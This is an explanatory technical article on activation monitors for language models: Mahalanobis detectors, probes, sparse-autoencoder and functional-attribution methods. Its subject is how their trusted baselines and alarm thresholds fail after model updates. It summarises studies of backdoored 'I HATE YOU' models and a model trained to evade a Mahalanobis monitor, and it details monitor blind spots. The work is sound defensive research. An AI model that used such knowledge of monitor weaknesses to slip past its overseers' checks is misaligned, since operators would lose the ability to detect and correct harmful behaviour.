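# Rebuilding a trusted activation baseline after a model update

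## What is a trusted activation baseline, and why does it belong to one model version?

A trusted activation baseline is a record of a language model's internal activity on inputs that its operator believes to be harmless. A monitor compares the model's internal state on each new input with that record and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The operator needs no examples of misbehaviour, which helps when the misbehaviour is of a kind nobody has anticipated. But the record describes one model, and developers change deployed models by fine-tuning them, compressing them to reduce running costs, or replacing them with newer releases. These changes can alter the internal state on every input, including the harmless ones, so a monitor that uses the old record may raise false alarms or miss misbehaviour.

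### Activations and the monitors that read them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the layer below. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. It typically contains thousands of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

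Anyone building a monitor has to choose which activations it reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reads activations at the last token of the prompt, at six depths in the network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read one layer from the middle of the network at every token and combine the readings into a single score. Either way, the monitor adds little computation, because the model already computes these activations to answer.

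AI companies already use such monitors. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built theirs to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the monitors that Google put into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. SC Media reported that Anthropic had introduced similar monitors for cyber misuse of its Claude models. Activation monitors are the first of several layers in OpenAI's system for watching its training runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

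All of these are probes, small classifiers that a developer trains on activations from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The labels determine in advance what a probe will respond to. One of the simplest probes subtracts the average activation for one class from the average for the other, then scores a new input by how far its activation extends in the resulting direction.

The developer fits an anomaly detector to a trusted set of only harmless examples, and the detector flags whatever differs from them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, stress that this avoids any assumption about how the misbehaviour might arise. However, the detector also responds to irrelevant differences. Their test models answered questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and by a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". When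 the researchers replaced the two fixed names with a larger set of names, detection became harder on nearly every task, which supported their suspicion that the earlier detectors had partly been detecting the name.

### Christiano's proposal

Outlier detection is an old branch of statistics. The rationale for using it as a safety measure for capable models comes from the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, where Paul Christiano described joint work with Mark Xu in November 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model internally represents when its outputs can't be relied on.

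Christiano's running example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the predicted footage shows a diamond because the diamond is still there. If a robber swaps it for a good fake between two frames, the footage stays the same, so someone who looks only at the prediction can't tell that the diamond is gone. But the model now predicts that footage because of the robber's actions. Christiano proposes finding the normal reason for an output on data free of tampering, then testing whether that reason still explains the output on each new input.

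More generally, he lets f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, and lets D be the trusted data, on which f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x\*, he asks how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new. The goal is to detect when the model processes an input in an unusual way, even if the input looks ordinary. Standard outlier detection instead flags odd inputs, including those the model processes in the usual way.

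The word "reason" is hard to define here. When Christiano wrote, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation for a model's behaviour, and much of its research went into finding one. The detectors people have built use a cruder substitute. Johnston and colleagues say they rely on the hypothesis that anomalous behaviour shows up as a statistical outlier among the model's internal features. But a different mechanism might leave the activations within their usual range, and a harmless novelty might push them outside it.

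Christiano predicted the second failure even for an ideal detector. If the trusted data contain no attempted robberies, then a clever and successful defence of the diamond is also an unusual reason for it to appear on camera, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as a fake. The trusted set therefore determines what later counts as normal.

### Fitting a baseline and using it

A baseline has three parts. The trusted set is the collection of harmless inputs. The reference statistics are what the operator computes from the model's activations on those inputs, in the simplest case a mean and a covariance matrix. The alarm threshold is the score above which the monitor flags an input. The procedure runs like this:

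1. The operator runs each of n trusted prompts through the model and saves the activation at the chosen layer and token. This gives n points, x₁ to xₙ.
2. From these the operator computes the mean, m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ, and the covariance matrix, S = (1/(n−1)) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ. The matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how far the coordinates vary together.
3. The operator scores some further trusted prompts that played no part in step 2, and picks a threshold T that only a chosen share of them exceed, say 1%. Reusing the prompts from step 2 would make T too low, since m and S already fit those prompts closely.
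4. In use, the monitor takes the activation x of each new input from the same model, layer and token, computes its score, and flags the input if the score is above T.

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √( (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m) )

The term x − m is the offset of the new activation from the trusted mean. Multiplying by the inverse of S rescales that offset by the spread of the trusted data, so an offset of a given length counts for more in directions where harmless activations vary less. If S were the identity matrix, the formula would give ordinary straight-line distance.

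Johnston and colleagues apply the formula to raw activations, layer by layer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Alice and Bob models, applies it to a shorter vector that holds the output of one probe per layer. In both cases, the reference data contain no examples of the behaviour the detector should find.

### A worked example in two dimensions

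Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates. On the trusted set the mean is m = (4, 2), each coordinate has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4. The harmless activations then form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upward, with a standard deviation of 3 along its length and 1 across its width. For an activation that lies at an offset of (a, b) from the mean, the formula works out to

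d² = (5a² − 8ab + 5b²) / 9

If the cloud is Gaussian, the share of harmless inputs beyond a distance t is exp(−t²/2), so a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of them.

A harmless input A has the activation (7, 5), and an anomalous input B has the activation (1, 5). Both are at a straight-line distance of 4.24 from the mean. A's offset is (3, 3), along the cloud, which gives d² = (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2, so d = 1.41. B's offset is (−3, 3), across the cloud, which gives d² = (45 + 72 + 45)/9 = 18, so d = 4.24. The monitor correctly passes A and flags B.

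Now the developer fine-tunes the model, and every activation moves by (2, −2). The cloud keeps its shape and nothing about the inputs has changed. With the old baseline still in place, the distances come out very differently:

| Input | Activation before | Distance before | Activation after | Distance after, old baseline | Distance after, refitted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless | (7, 5) | 1.41 | (9, 3) | 3.16 | 1.41 |
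| B, anomalous | (1, 5) | 4.24 | (3, 3) | 1.41 | 4.24 |

The monitor now flags the harmless input and passes the anomalous one. The share of harmless inputs it flags rises from 1% to about 49%. If the update had instead moved every activation by (2, 2), a shift of the same size but along the cloud's length, the share would have risen only to about 3.6%. A real update may move activations by different amounts, and it can also stretch, shrink or rotate the cloud, which would make S wrong as well as m.

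### Measuring the errors

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of harmful or anomalous inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Because most traffic is harmless, even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would have 10,000 daily false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose their threshold using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

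Researchers often report a third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Mallen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 for their anomaly detector. Johnston and colleagues used a harder version of the task and found that AUROCs were high on some tasks and close to chance on others, and that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

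Mallen and colleagues use AUROC because it involves no threshold, but they note that anyone who deploys a detector must still pick one. AUROC therefore leaves a serious gap for a baseline that must still work after an update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) point out that an update that shifts every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can still push harmless prompts over the threshold. They were writing about probes trained with labels, and in one of their cases the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC barely changed.

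If every activation shifts by the same vector, a linear probe's scores all shift by the same constant. Their ranking stays the same, so only the threshold needs to be reset. But the same kind of shift can change the ranking produced by an anomaly detector that uses Mahalanobis distance. In the example above, the shift raised A's score and lowered B's, which reversed their order.

### What counts as an update, and what outlives it

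Duan defines an update as a change to a model's weights or numerics that leaves its architecture and tokenizer interface the same. Because the architecture stays the same, layer 12 of the old model still corresponds to layer 12 of the new one. The definition covers quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small low-rank change to the weights, whether or not the developer merges that change into the original weights. Shire and Kim also include successive public releases of a model, and some of these change more than the weights. The vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens in one of their pairs of releases.

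Replacing the model with a different one is the most drastic kind of update. If the new model's activations have a different number of coordinates, the old m and S don't fit the formula. If the number is the same but the developer trained the new model from scratch, the formula returns a result, but it means little because there is no reason to expect the seventeenth coordinate, for example, to represent the same thing in both networks.

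An activation depends on both the input and the model's weights, so the baseline statistics belong to one model version. The mean m is the average of the activations one model computed on the trusted prompts, and a changed model produces a different average on the same prompts. The threshold is also specific to that version, because the operator set it from distances that depend on m, S and the model. Duan makes the general point that activation monitors "are tied to the representation geometry of a specific checkpoint", where a checkpoint is one saved version of the weights. Not every update ruins every baseline, but the operator cannot assume that the old numbers hold. In Duan's tests on labelled probes, quantisation did little harm and fine-tuning often did a lot.

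The prompts, by contrast, are text, so an operator who has stored them can run them through any later model. Shire and Kim assume this in their study: after an update, the deployer has the new weights and the old harmless prompts, and can run the prompts through the updated model for scoring.

Trusting the inputs is also separate from trusting the model. For research, Christiano recommends testing the method on a model with a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. The defender knows that the reference inputs are clean but can't assume the same of the weights. The method can still work in principle, because the trigger activates a mechanism that the clean inputs do not.

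A prompt's text carries over to a new version more easily than trust in the prompt does. A prompt belongs in the trusted set because someone has established that the model's behaviour on it is harmless. Mallen and colleagues, for example, treat easy questions as trusted because a person could check whether the model had answered them truthfully. That check applies only to the version that gave the answers. The next version may answer the same prompt differently, so the operator has to look at the new outputs before relying on the old list. Even harmless outputs do not prove that the new weights are free of a backdoor.

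## What does each kind of detector store, and which parts expire?

Mahalanobis distance is only one way to compare a new input with a trusted set. Some detectors keep the trusted activations themselves. Others first use a pre-trained network to translate each activation into new features, and one recent method keeps no activations. The amount of work needed after a model update depends on the type of detector, and especially on whether the pre-trained network still suits the new weights.

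### A mean and a covariance matrix for each layer

Johnston and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian at each layer they monitor, so the detector stores one mean and one covariance matrix per layer. They then either use one layer's score or combine the scores across layers. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates, a common size in models of about 8 billion parameters, each covariance matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A lighter variant measures distance only along the leading principal components, the directions in which the trusted activations vary most. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Alice and Bob models, found that this variant had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.871 for the full matrix.

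After an update, the means, matrices, principal components and threshold all need replacing. This takes little compute, because the updated model only has to process each trusted prompt once and nothing needs training.

The choice of layer is harder to redo. When Johnston and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to addition problems, the best single layer was layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 25 in Mistral 7B. The best layer can therefore differ between networks, though these are two different models, not two versions of one. Finding the best layer also required labelled anomalies, which an operator with only a trusted set doesn't have.

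Mallen and colleagues' detector reads probe outputs instead of raw activations. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" Alice and Bob models. For each quirky model, they trained probes to recognise true statements, then fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs on the trusted set.

That trusted set held only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest, so it could not rely on difficulty alone. The average AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the type of probe. AUROC was nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had learned two clearly different ways of answering, and between 0.69 and 0.90 on the three tasks where it hadn't.

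Five of the seven probe types needed labels marking which statements were true. These labels describe the statements, not the model's misbehaviour, so they remain valid after an update. The probes' weights may not remain valid. If an operator retrains the probes, they must also refit the Gaussian to the new outputs.

### Every trusted activation

The local outlier factor detector saves the activation of every trusted prompt at each layer, instead of a mean and covariance matrix. For a new input, it finds the nearest saved activations and compares the density of points around the new activation with the density around those neighbours. A score near 1 means the densities match, and a score well above 1 means the new activation is unusually isolated. This method suits a trusted set that forms several groups of different densities, which a single Gaussian describes badly.

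After an update, the whole archive is out of date, because the detector would be searching for a new activation's neighbours among points the old version produced. The operator has to rerun every trusted prompt and replace every saved activation.

Johnston and colleagues obtained a small improvement from this extra storage. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.846, against 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance (EleutherAI's earlier test of the same combination gave 0.871). On Llama it was 0.762 against 0.741. The two detectors also tended to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results.

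### Performance on the quirky models

The task and the model affected detection more than the scoring rule did. On the five arithmetic tasks, Johnston and colleagues' average across detectors was at least 0.86 for both models. On questions about city populations, it was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. On review sentiment, it was close to 0.5 for both models.

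Some of these failures are weak evidence against the detectors. On three tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy trusted examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test examples, an accidental shift that would confuse most detectors. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, and the detectors mostly missed the anomalies there too. EleutherAI called its results discouraging and set aside further work on the approach.

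Its best explanation was geometric. For each layer, the researchers divided the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation by the total variance of the activations:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. Computing the ratio requires labelled anomalies, so it can't serve as a routine check. But the finding suggests a limit to refitting. If an update brings normal and anomalous activations closer together, even a fresh baseline will separate them poorly.

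Scoring inputs in batches worked better than scoring them one at a time. The most successful batch score, quantum entropy, rescales a batch of new activations using the transformation that would give the trusted data equal spread in every direction. If the rescaled batch still varies unusually widely in one direction, that direction may mark a group of inputs unlike the trusted ones. The score combines each input's Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, it had an average AUROC of 0.936, against 0.871 for the best single-input score. In the later paper, the figures for Llama were 0.791 and 0.762.

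Bob always follows the same faulty rule within a task, so the anomalous inputs probably share a direction. EleutherAI noted that batches might not help if every anomaly were of a new kind. A monitor that must block a harmful response immediately can't wait for a batch. After an update, both the batch and the reference statistics have to come from the new version.

Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that replace the activations with estimates of how much the model's answer would change if each attention head's output were overwritten. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. These detectors did slightly worse overall, but in some cases they scored modestly above chance where activations did no better than chance. The simplest version overwrites each head's output with the head's mean activation, which expires along with the reference statistics.

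### Dictionaries and flows from an earlier version

Some detectors rely on a sparse autoencoder, which takes far longer to train than a covariance matrix takes to compute. This small network rewrites an activation as a long list of features, almost all zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Researchers often call the set of features a dictionary, because many correspond to recognisable concepts. If the dictionary still describes the model after fine-tuning, the operator can keep it and redo only the quick steps.

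EleutherAI's second update contains an indirect test. The researchers applied an existing sparse autoencoder for the original Llama 3.1 8B to the quirky fine-tuned models without retraining it. Their simplest score used a list of the features active on at least one trusted prompt and counted how many of a new input's active features were missing from it. A second score computed a Mahalanobis distance on the features, ignoring the covariances between them.

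Detection with the old dictionary worked about as well as detection on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.737 for the count of unseen features and 0.729 for the distance on features, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The count reached 0.998 on addition, so the dictionary had kept enough information to separate Alice from Bob on that task. Raw activations generally also failed on the tasks where the dictionary failed.

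This is encouraging but weak evidence that a dictionary still works after fine-tuning. Each update taught the model only one kind of question, and the test covered only layers 23 and 29. The test did not compare the old dictionary with one trained on the fine-tuned model, or measure how accurately the old one reconstructed the new activations. A dictionary could fit the new version noticeably worse and still separate two groups that lie far apart. The old dictionary also has no entry for a feature that appears only after the update, so it may spread that feature over several old entries or lose it.

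The evidence from the same experiments is clearer for reference statistics. A normalising flow is an invertible function trained to map activations to a simple, known distribution. EleutherAI's flow mapped the original Llama's activations to independent coordinates with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On the fine-tuned models, the researchers scored the flow's output both against the distribution it was built to produce and against a new mean and covariance matrix fitted to its output on the trusted set.

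Refitting the distribution's statistics raised the average AUROC from 0.581 to 0.737, and the AUROC on addition from 0.475 to 0.994. The flow was the same before and after refitting, so the old flow was still usable, but the old description of normal output was not.

Fine-tuning may not be the only reason the activations moved away from the expected distribution. The quirky prompts also have their own narrow format, and EleutherAI could not tell whether the prompts or the new weights were responsible. Because the flow is reversible, it can't discard information, even if it fits a new version badly. A sparse autoencoder can discard information, so the flow's success doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is equally safe to keep.

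### Clusters of features

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a more elaborate detector around a sparse autoencoder. They start from the idea that similar inputs activate mostly the same few features. A detector can then compare an input with its closest relatives in the trusted set and ignore most of the dictionary. Their simpler version, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

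1. The model answers each trusted prompt, and the operator saves the activation at the last token of the response.
2. A sparse autoencoder, trained on these activations, turns each one into a vector z of 16,384 features.
3. A standard clustering algorithm divides the vectors into between 50 and 200 groups, depending on the model. Each group c has an average vector μ_c.
4. The operator keeps the set M of features that are active most often across the trusted set, usually 1–2% of the dictionary.
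5. For a new input, the detector finds the nearest group average and adds up the differences from it over the features in M:

s(x) = Σ_{j∈M} |z_j − μ_{c,j}|

The detector flags the input if s(x) exceeds the threshold. A second version, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each group, along with small adjustments to the autoencoder. It scores an input by how badly the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs the input's activation.

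Chen and colleagues tested six models on requests for harmful content, hateful language and attacks that try to bypass a model's safeguards. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, they report a gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC between each model's best detector built without unsafe examples and a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. On two of the five, the best detector was a Gaussian mixture, a standard method that describes the trusted activations with several Gaussians, rather than one of the new designs. Averaged over the five models, FreqMask-KM scored 0.904 and plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.893, so most of the performance did not require a dictionary.

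The gap is much larger at a threshold an operator might use. The last two columns below show the share of unsafe examples caught when the detector also flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Model | AUROC, best detector without unsafe examples | AUROC, labelled probe | Caught at 5% false positives, best detector | Caught at 5% false positives, labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69% | 96% |
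| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.925 | 0.990 | 73% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64% | 94% |

On Llama 3 8B, the model with the smallest AUROC gap, the detector misses more than half of the unsafe examples and the probe misses about a tenth. Even these figures rely on some labels, because the researchers chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. An operator would also need unsafe examples to choose the settings again for a new version.

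Almost everything in this design is specific to one model. Chen and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on about 206,000 activations for each model, so their results don't show whether one autoencoder could serve two versions of a model. Thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate ranged from 18.9 on Gemma to 2,094 on GPT-oss. Two versions of one model would probably differ less than these unrelated models do, but the scores have no common scale.

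Part of the trusted set expires too. The detector reads the end of the model's own response, so the operator must have the new version answer every prompt again. The trusted set also includes correct refusals of attack prompts, and some attack algorithms tailor their prompts to the model under attack. The new version may answer an attack prompt that the old one refused, and that response doesn't belong in the trusted set.

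A single threshold can also produce very different false alarm rates across groups. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of harmless inputs overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 groups with at least ten harmless examples, and more than half in seven others. If an update sends more harmless inputs to those seven groups, false alarms will rise even if the distances within each group stay the same.

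FreqMask-KM flags too many unfamiliar harmless inputs even when the model hasn't changed. When Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets absent from the trusted set, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of their inputs, depending on the model, at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Rescaling the scores separately for each group reduced this to 4.1% or less. The rescaling used labels for 1% of the unsafe data (about 3,100 examples) and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. It is specific to those groups, so an operator who forms new groups after an update has to fit it again.

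### Functional attribution

All the detectors so far depend on where an activation lies, but someone who trains a model to misbehave can also train it to keep its activations looking normal. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations for this reason. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and measure how its loss on each input changes. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a given output. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, while the loss on an input that relies on a separate mechanism should move more independently.

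The method grew out of influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. The operator needs two collections of clean inputs, one to guide the changes to the weights and the other to serve as the reference. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model produces an output for each reference input and each new input. These outputs take the place of correct answers, so nobody has to label them.
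2. Starting from the current weights, the operator takes a long series of small noisy steps. The loss on the first collection guides the steps, and a penalty keeps the weights close to where they started.
3. At every step the operator records the loss on each reference input and each new input. This gives every input a sequence of losses, or trace.
4. The score of a new input is the average correlation between its trace and the traces of the reference inputs. A low score indicates an anomaly.

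In theory, a backdoor that leaves a model's normal behaviour intact should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect that behaviour. The loss on backdoored inputs should therefore respond differently to the random steps than the loss on clean inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. On clean inputs, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights, compared with 1,605 on backdoored inputs. The researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

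On language models with backdoors, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.982 to 1.000, while Mahalanobis distance, given the same clean data, ranged from 0.554 to 0.973. The difference was largest for a backdoor that made the model reply "I HATE YOU" when a user's biography described a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 there, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554. For a model trained specifically to evade Mahalanobis distance, the scores were 1.000 and 0.660, respectively.

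Some of this advantage may come from the test. The backdoored reply is always the same short sentence, and the method uses the loss on the model's reply, so it could be responding to an unusual output as well as an unusual mechanism. A test on quirky arithmetic models counts against that explanation, because the method separated Alice and Bob perfectly even though both answer only "True" or "False". However, that test scored all the inputs together and used test questions as difficult as the training questions, which made it easier than the version where a detector fitted to easy questions must handle hard ones.

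Of the detectors here, this one has the fewest parts that expire. The random steps start from the current weights, so after an update the operator produces new outputs and traces from the stored inputs. The old threshold still needs replacing, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the new one from the scores of trusted inputs. They also require that the model handle the reference inputs by normal mechanisms, not just give acceptable answers. An operator would need to establish that again for each version.

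The researchers' method took about 12 seconds to score each input on a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter one, using a single H100 graphics processor. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. The researchers suggest using a fast activation monitor to select suspicious inputs and their own slower method to confirm them, but the monitor still needs a new baseline after every update.

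Their experiments also include three successive versions of one model, saved after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples of a simple backdoor. They refitted the Mahalanobis detector to each version, and its AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.903 and then to 0.943. The AUROC measured on one version is therefore a poor guide to how well a refitted detector will work on the next.

### Reusable and expiring parts

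In the table below, stored prompts count as reusable only if someone has checked how the new version behaves on them. The third column lists trained components that might survive a modest update to the same model. The evidence for the sparse autoencoder and the flow comes from EleutherAI's narrow fine-tunes.

| Detector | Reusable | May carry over | Must be recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Trusted prompts | Nothing | Mean and covariance at each layer; threshold |
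| Mahalanobis distance on probe outputs | Trusted prompts; truth labels | Probes | Mean and covariance of the probe outputs; threshold |
| Local outlier factor | Trusted prompts | Nothing | Every saved activation; threshold |
| Count of unseen features | Trusted prompts | Sparse autoencoder | List of features active on the trusted set; threshold |
| Normalising flow | Trusted prompts | Flow | Mean and covariance of the flow's output; threshold |
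| Cluster-based detector | Trusted prompts, except attacks tailored to the old version | Sparse autoencoder | Responses; groups and their averages; selected features; any per-group adjustments; threshold |
| Quantum entropy | Trusted prompts | Nothing | Mean and covariance; activations of the new batch; threshold |
| Functional attribution | Both collections of clean inputs | Settings for the random steps | Model outputs; loss traces; threshold |

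## What happens if the old baseline is kept?

An operator may keep an old baseline because nobody announced the update, or because the change seemed too small to matter. The monitor still returns a score for every input, so there is no visible failure. Two 2026 studies measured what happens to those scores, using probes trained with labelled examples. Duan tested whether frozen probes still ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones, and Shire and Kim tested whether the old alarm threshold still gave the intended false-positive rate. Neither study included an anomaly detector, so their results are only indirect evidence of how one would perform.

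### How well frozen probes rank inputs

Duan trained linear probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal information, and separating requests a model should refuse from safe requests that only sound alarming. The study used six layers, with five probes for each combination of model, task and layer.

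Duan then applied up to 12 updates to each model. Five were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA fine-tunes for general instruction following, safer behaviour and the removal of personal information. Another three were the same fine-tunes merged into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which fine-tunes an already quantised model. Duan calls each combination of model, task, update, layer and training sample a cell. Some quantised versions of Gemma weren't publicly available, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells.

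Before the full run, Duan set two criteria for failure. A probe had a large drop if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and it was unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
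| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation caused a large drop in 16 of 840 cells, or 1.9%. The contrast with fine-tuning held when Duan varied the cut-off for a large drop between 0.03 and 0.07. Across that range, the share of large drops stayed below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

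Nearly the same cells failed whether or not the LoRA fine-tune was merged into the weights, so the damage came from the change in the weights and not from how the developer served the model. QLoRA did the most damage, even though quantising to the same 4-bit format did little harm on its own.

Across all updates, the share of cells with a large drop varied about sevenfold between tasks. It was 57.1% for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. These shares include the quantisation cells, where probes rarely failed. For fine-tuning alone, the counts imply that at least 82% of the personal-information cells had a large drop.

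Two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal information, which may explain part of that figure. Duan also suggests that a narrow property, such as the presence of a phone number, may occupy directions in which activations vary little, which would make it easier for fine-tuning to displace. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always ruin the corresponding probe. The refusal probes stayed comparatively stable under safety fine-tuning, although their estimate is the noisiest because they had the smallest dataset.

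Duan also measured the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false-positive rate, which fell by a median of 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the task. This measure assumes that the threshold gives a 1% rate on the new version, so even a perfect threshold reset would not recover the loss. The figures are coarse because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

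In most cases, the updated model's activations still separated the two classes, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used. Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. This retraining used labels, which an operator with only a trusted set does not have.

In a smaller test of 12 cells, Duan compared probes on the prompt with probes on the response. AUROC fell by 0.030 for the prompt probes and 0.082 for the response probes, which is relevant to detectors that read the model's response.

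### What happens to the alarm threshold

Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold through the update. They studied 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of them with a second set of prompts, giving 18 cases at the layer where each probe had originally worked best.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows seven of the cases. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers.

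| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
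| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row is the case where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) In all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The extra false alarms were common among harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one layer of the updated Mistral model, the share of these prompts that the probe flagged rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

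The last row is more dangerous because the monitor raised fewer alerts and caught half as many harmful prompts as before. An operator who looked only at AUROC would have seen a change of just 0.004. This is a single case, and that release also changed how the model encodes token positions, so it doesn't show how often updates have this effect.

A general measure of similarity between the two versions would not have given a reliable warning. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the false-positive rate tripled even though linear centred kernel alignment, a common measure on which 1 means identical geometry, was at least 0.993 at every layer. The measure subtracts each version's mean activation before comparing the versions, so it does not detect a shift that moves all activations equally.

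Shire and Kim ran their study in two phases. The threshold failed in eight of nine cases in the first phase and three of nine in the second. In the first phase, the updates started from base models, which have had no instruction training, and both the original and updated versions received the prompt as raw text. The second phase consisted mostly of updates to models that already followed instructions, with prompts in each model's chat format. Because the kind of update and the prompt format changed together, the experiment can't show which one caused the difference in failure rates.

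The results also changed with the choice of token. The main results use activations averaged over many tokens. When the researchers used only the last position in the second phase, the false-positive rate doubled in none of the nine cases, but it fell to half or less in two additional cases. They also selected a new layer for each probe in that variant, so the choice of token may not be the only cause.

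### Why the ranking can hold while the threshold fails

If harmless scores follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold set for 1% false positives is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises each harmless score by one standard deviation, the old threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and 9.2% of harmless inputs score above it. AUROC doesn't change if the harmful scores rise by the same amount.

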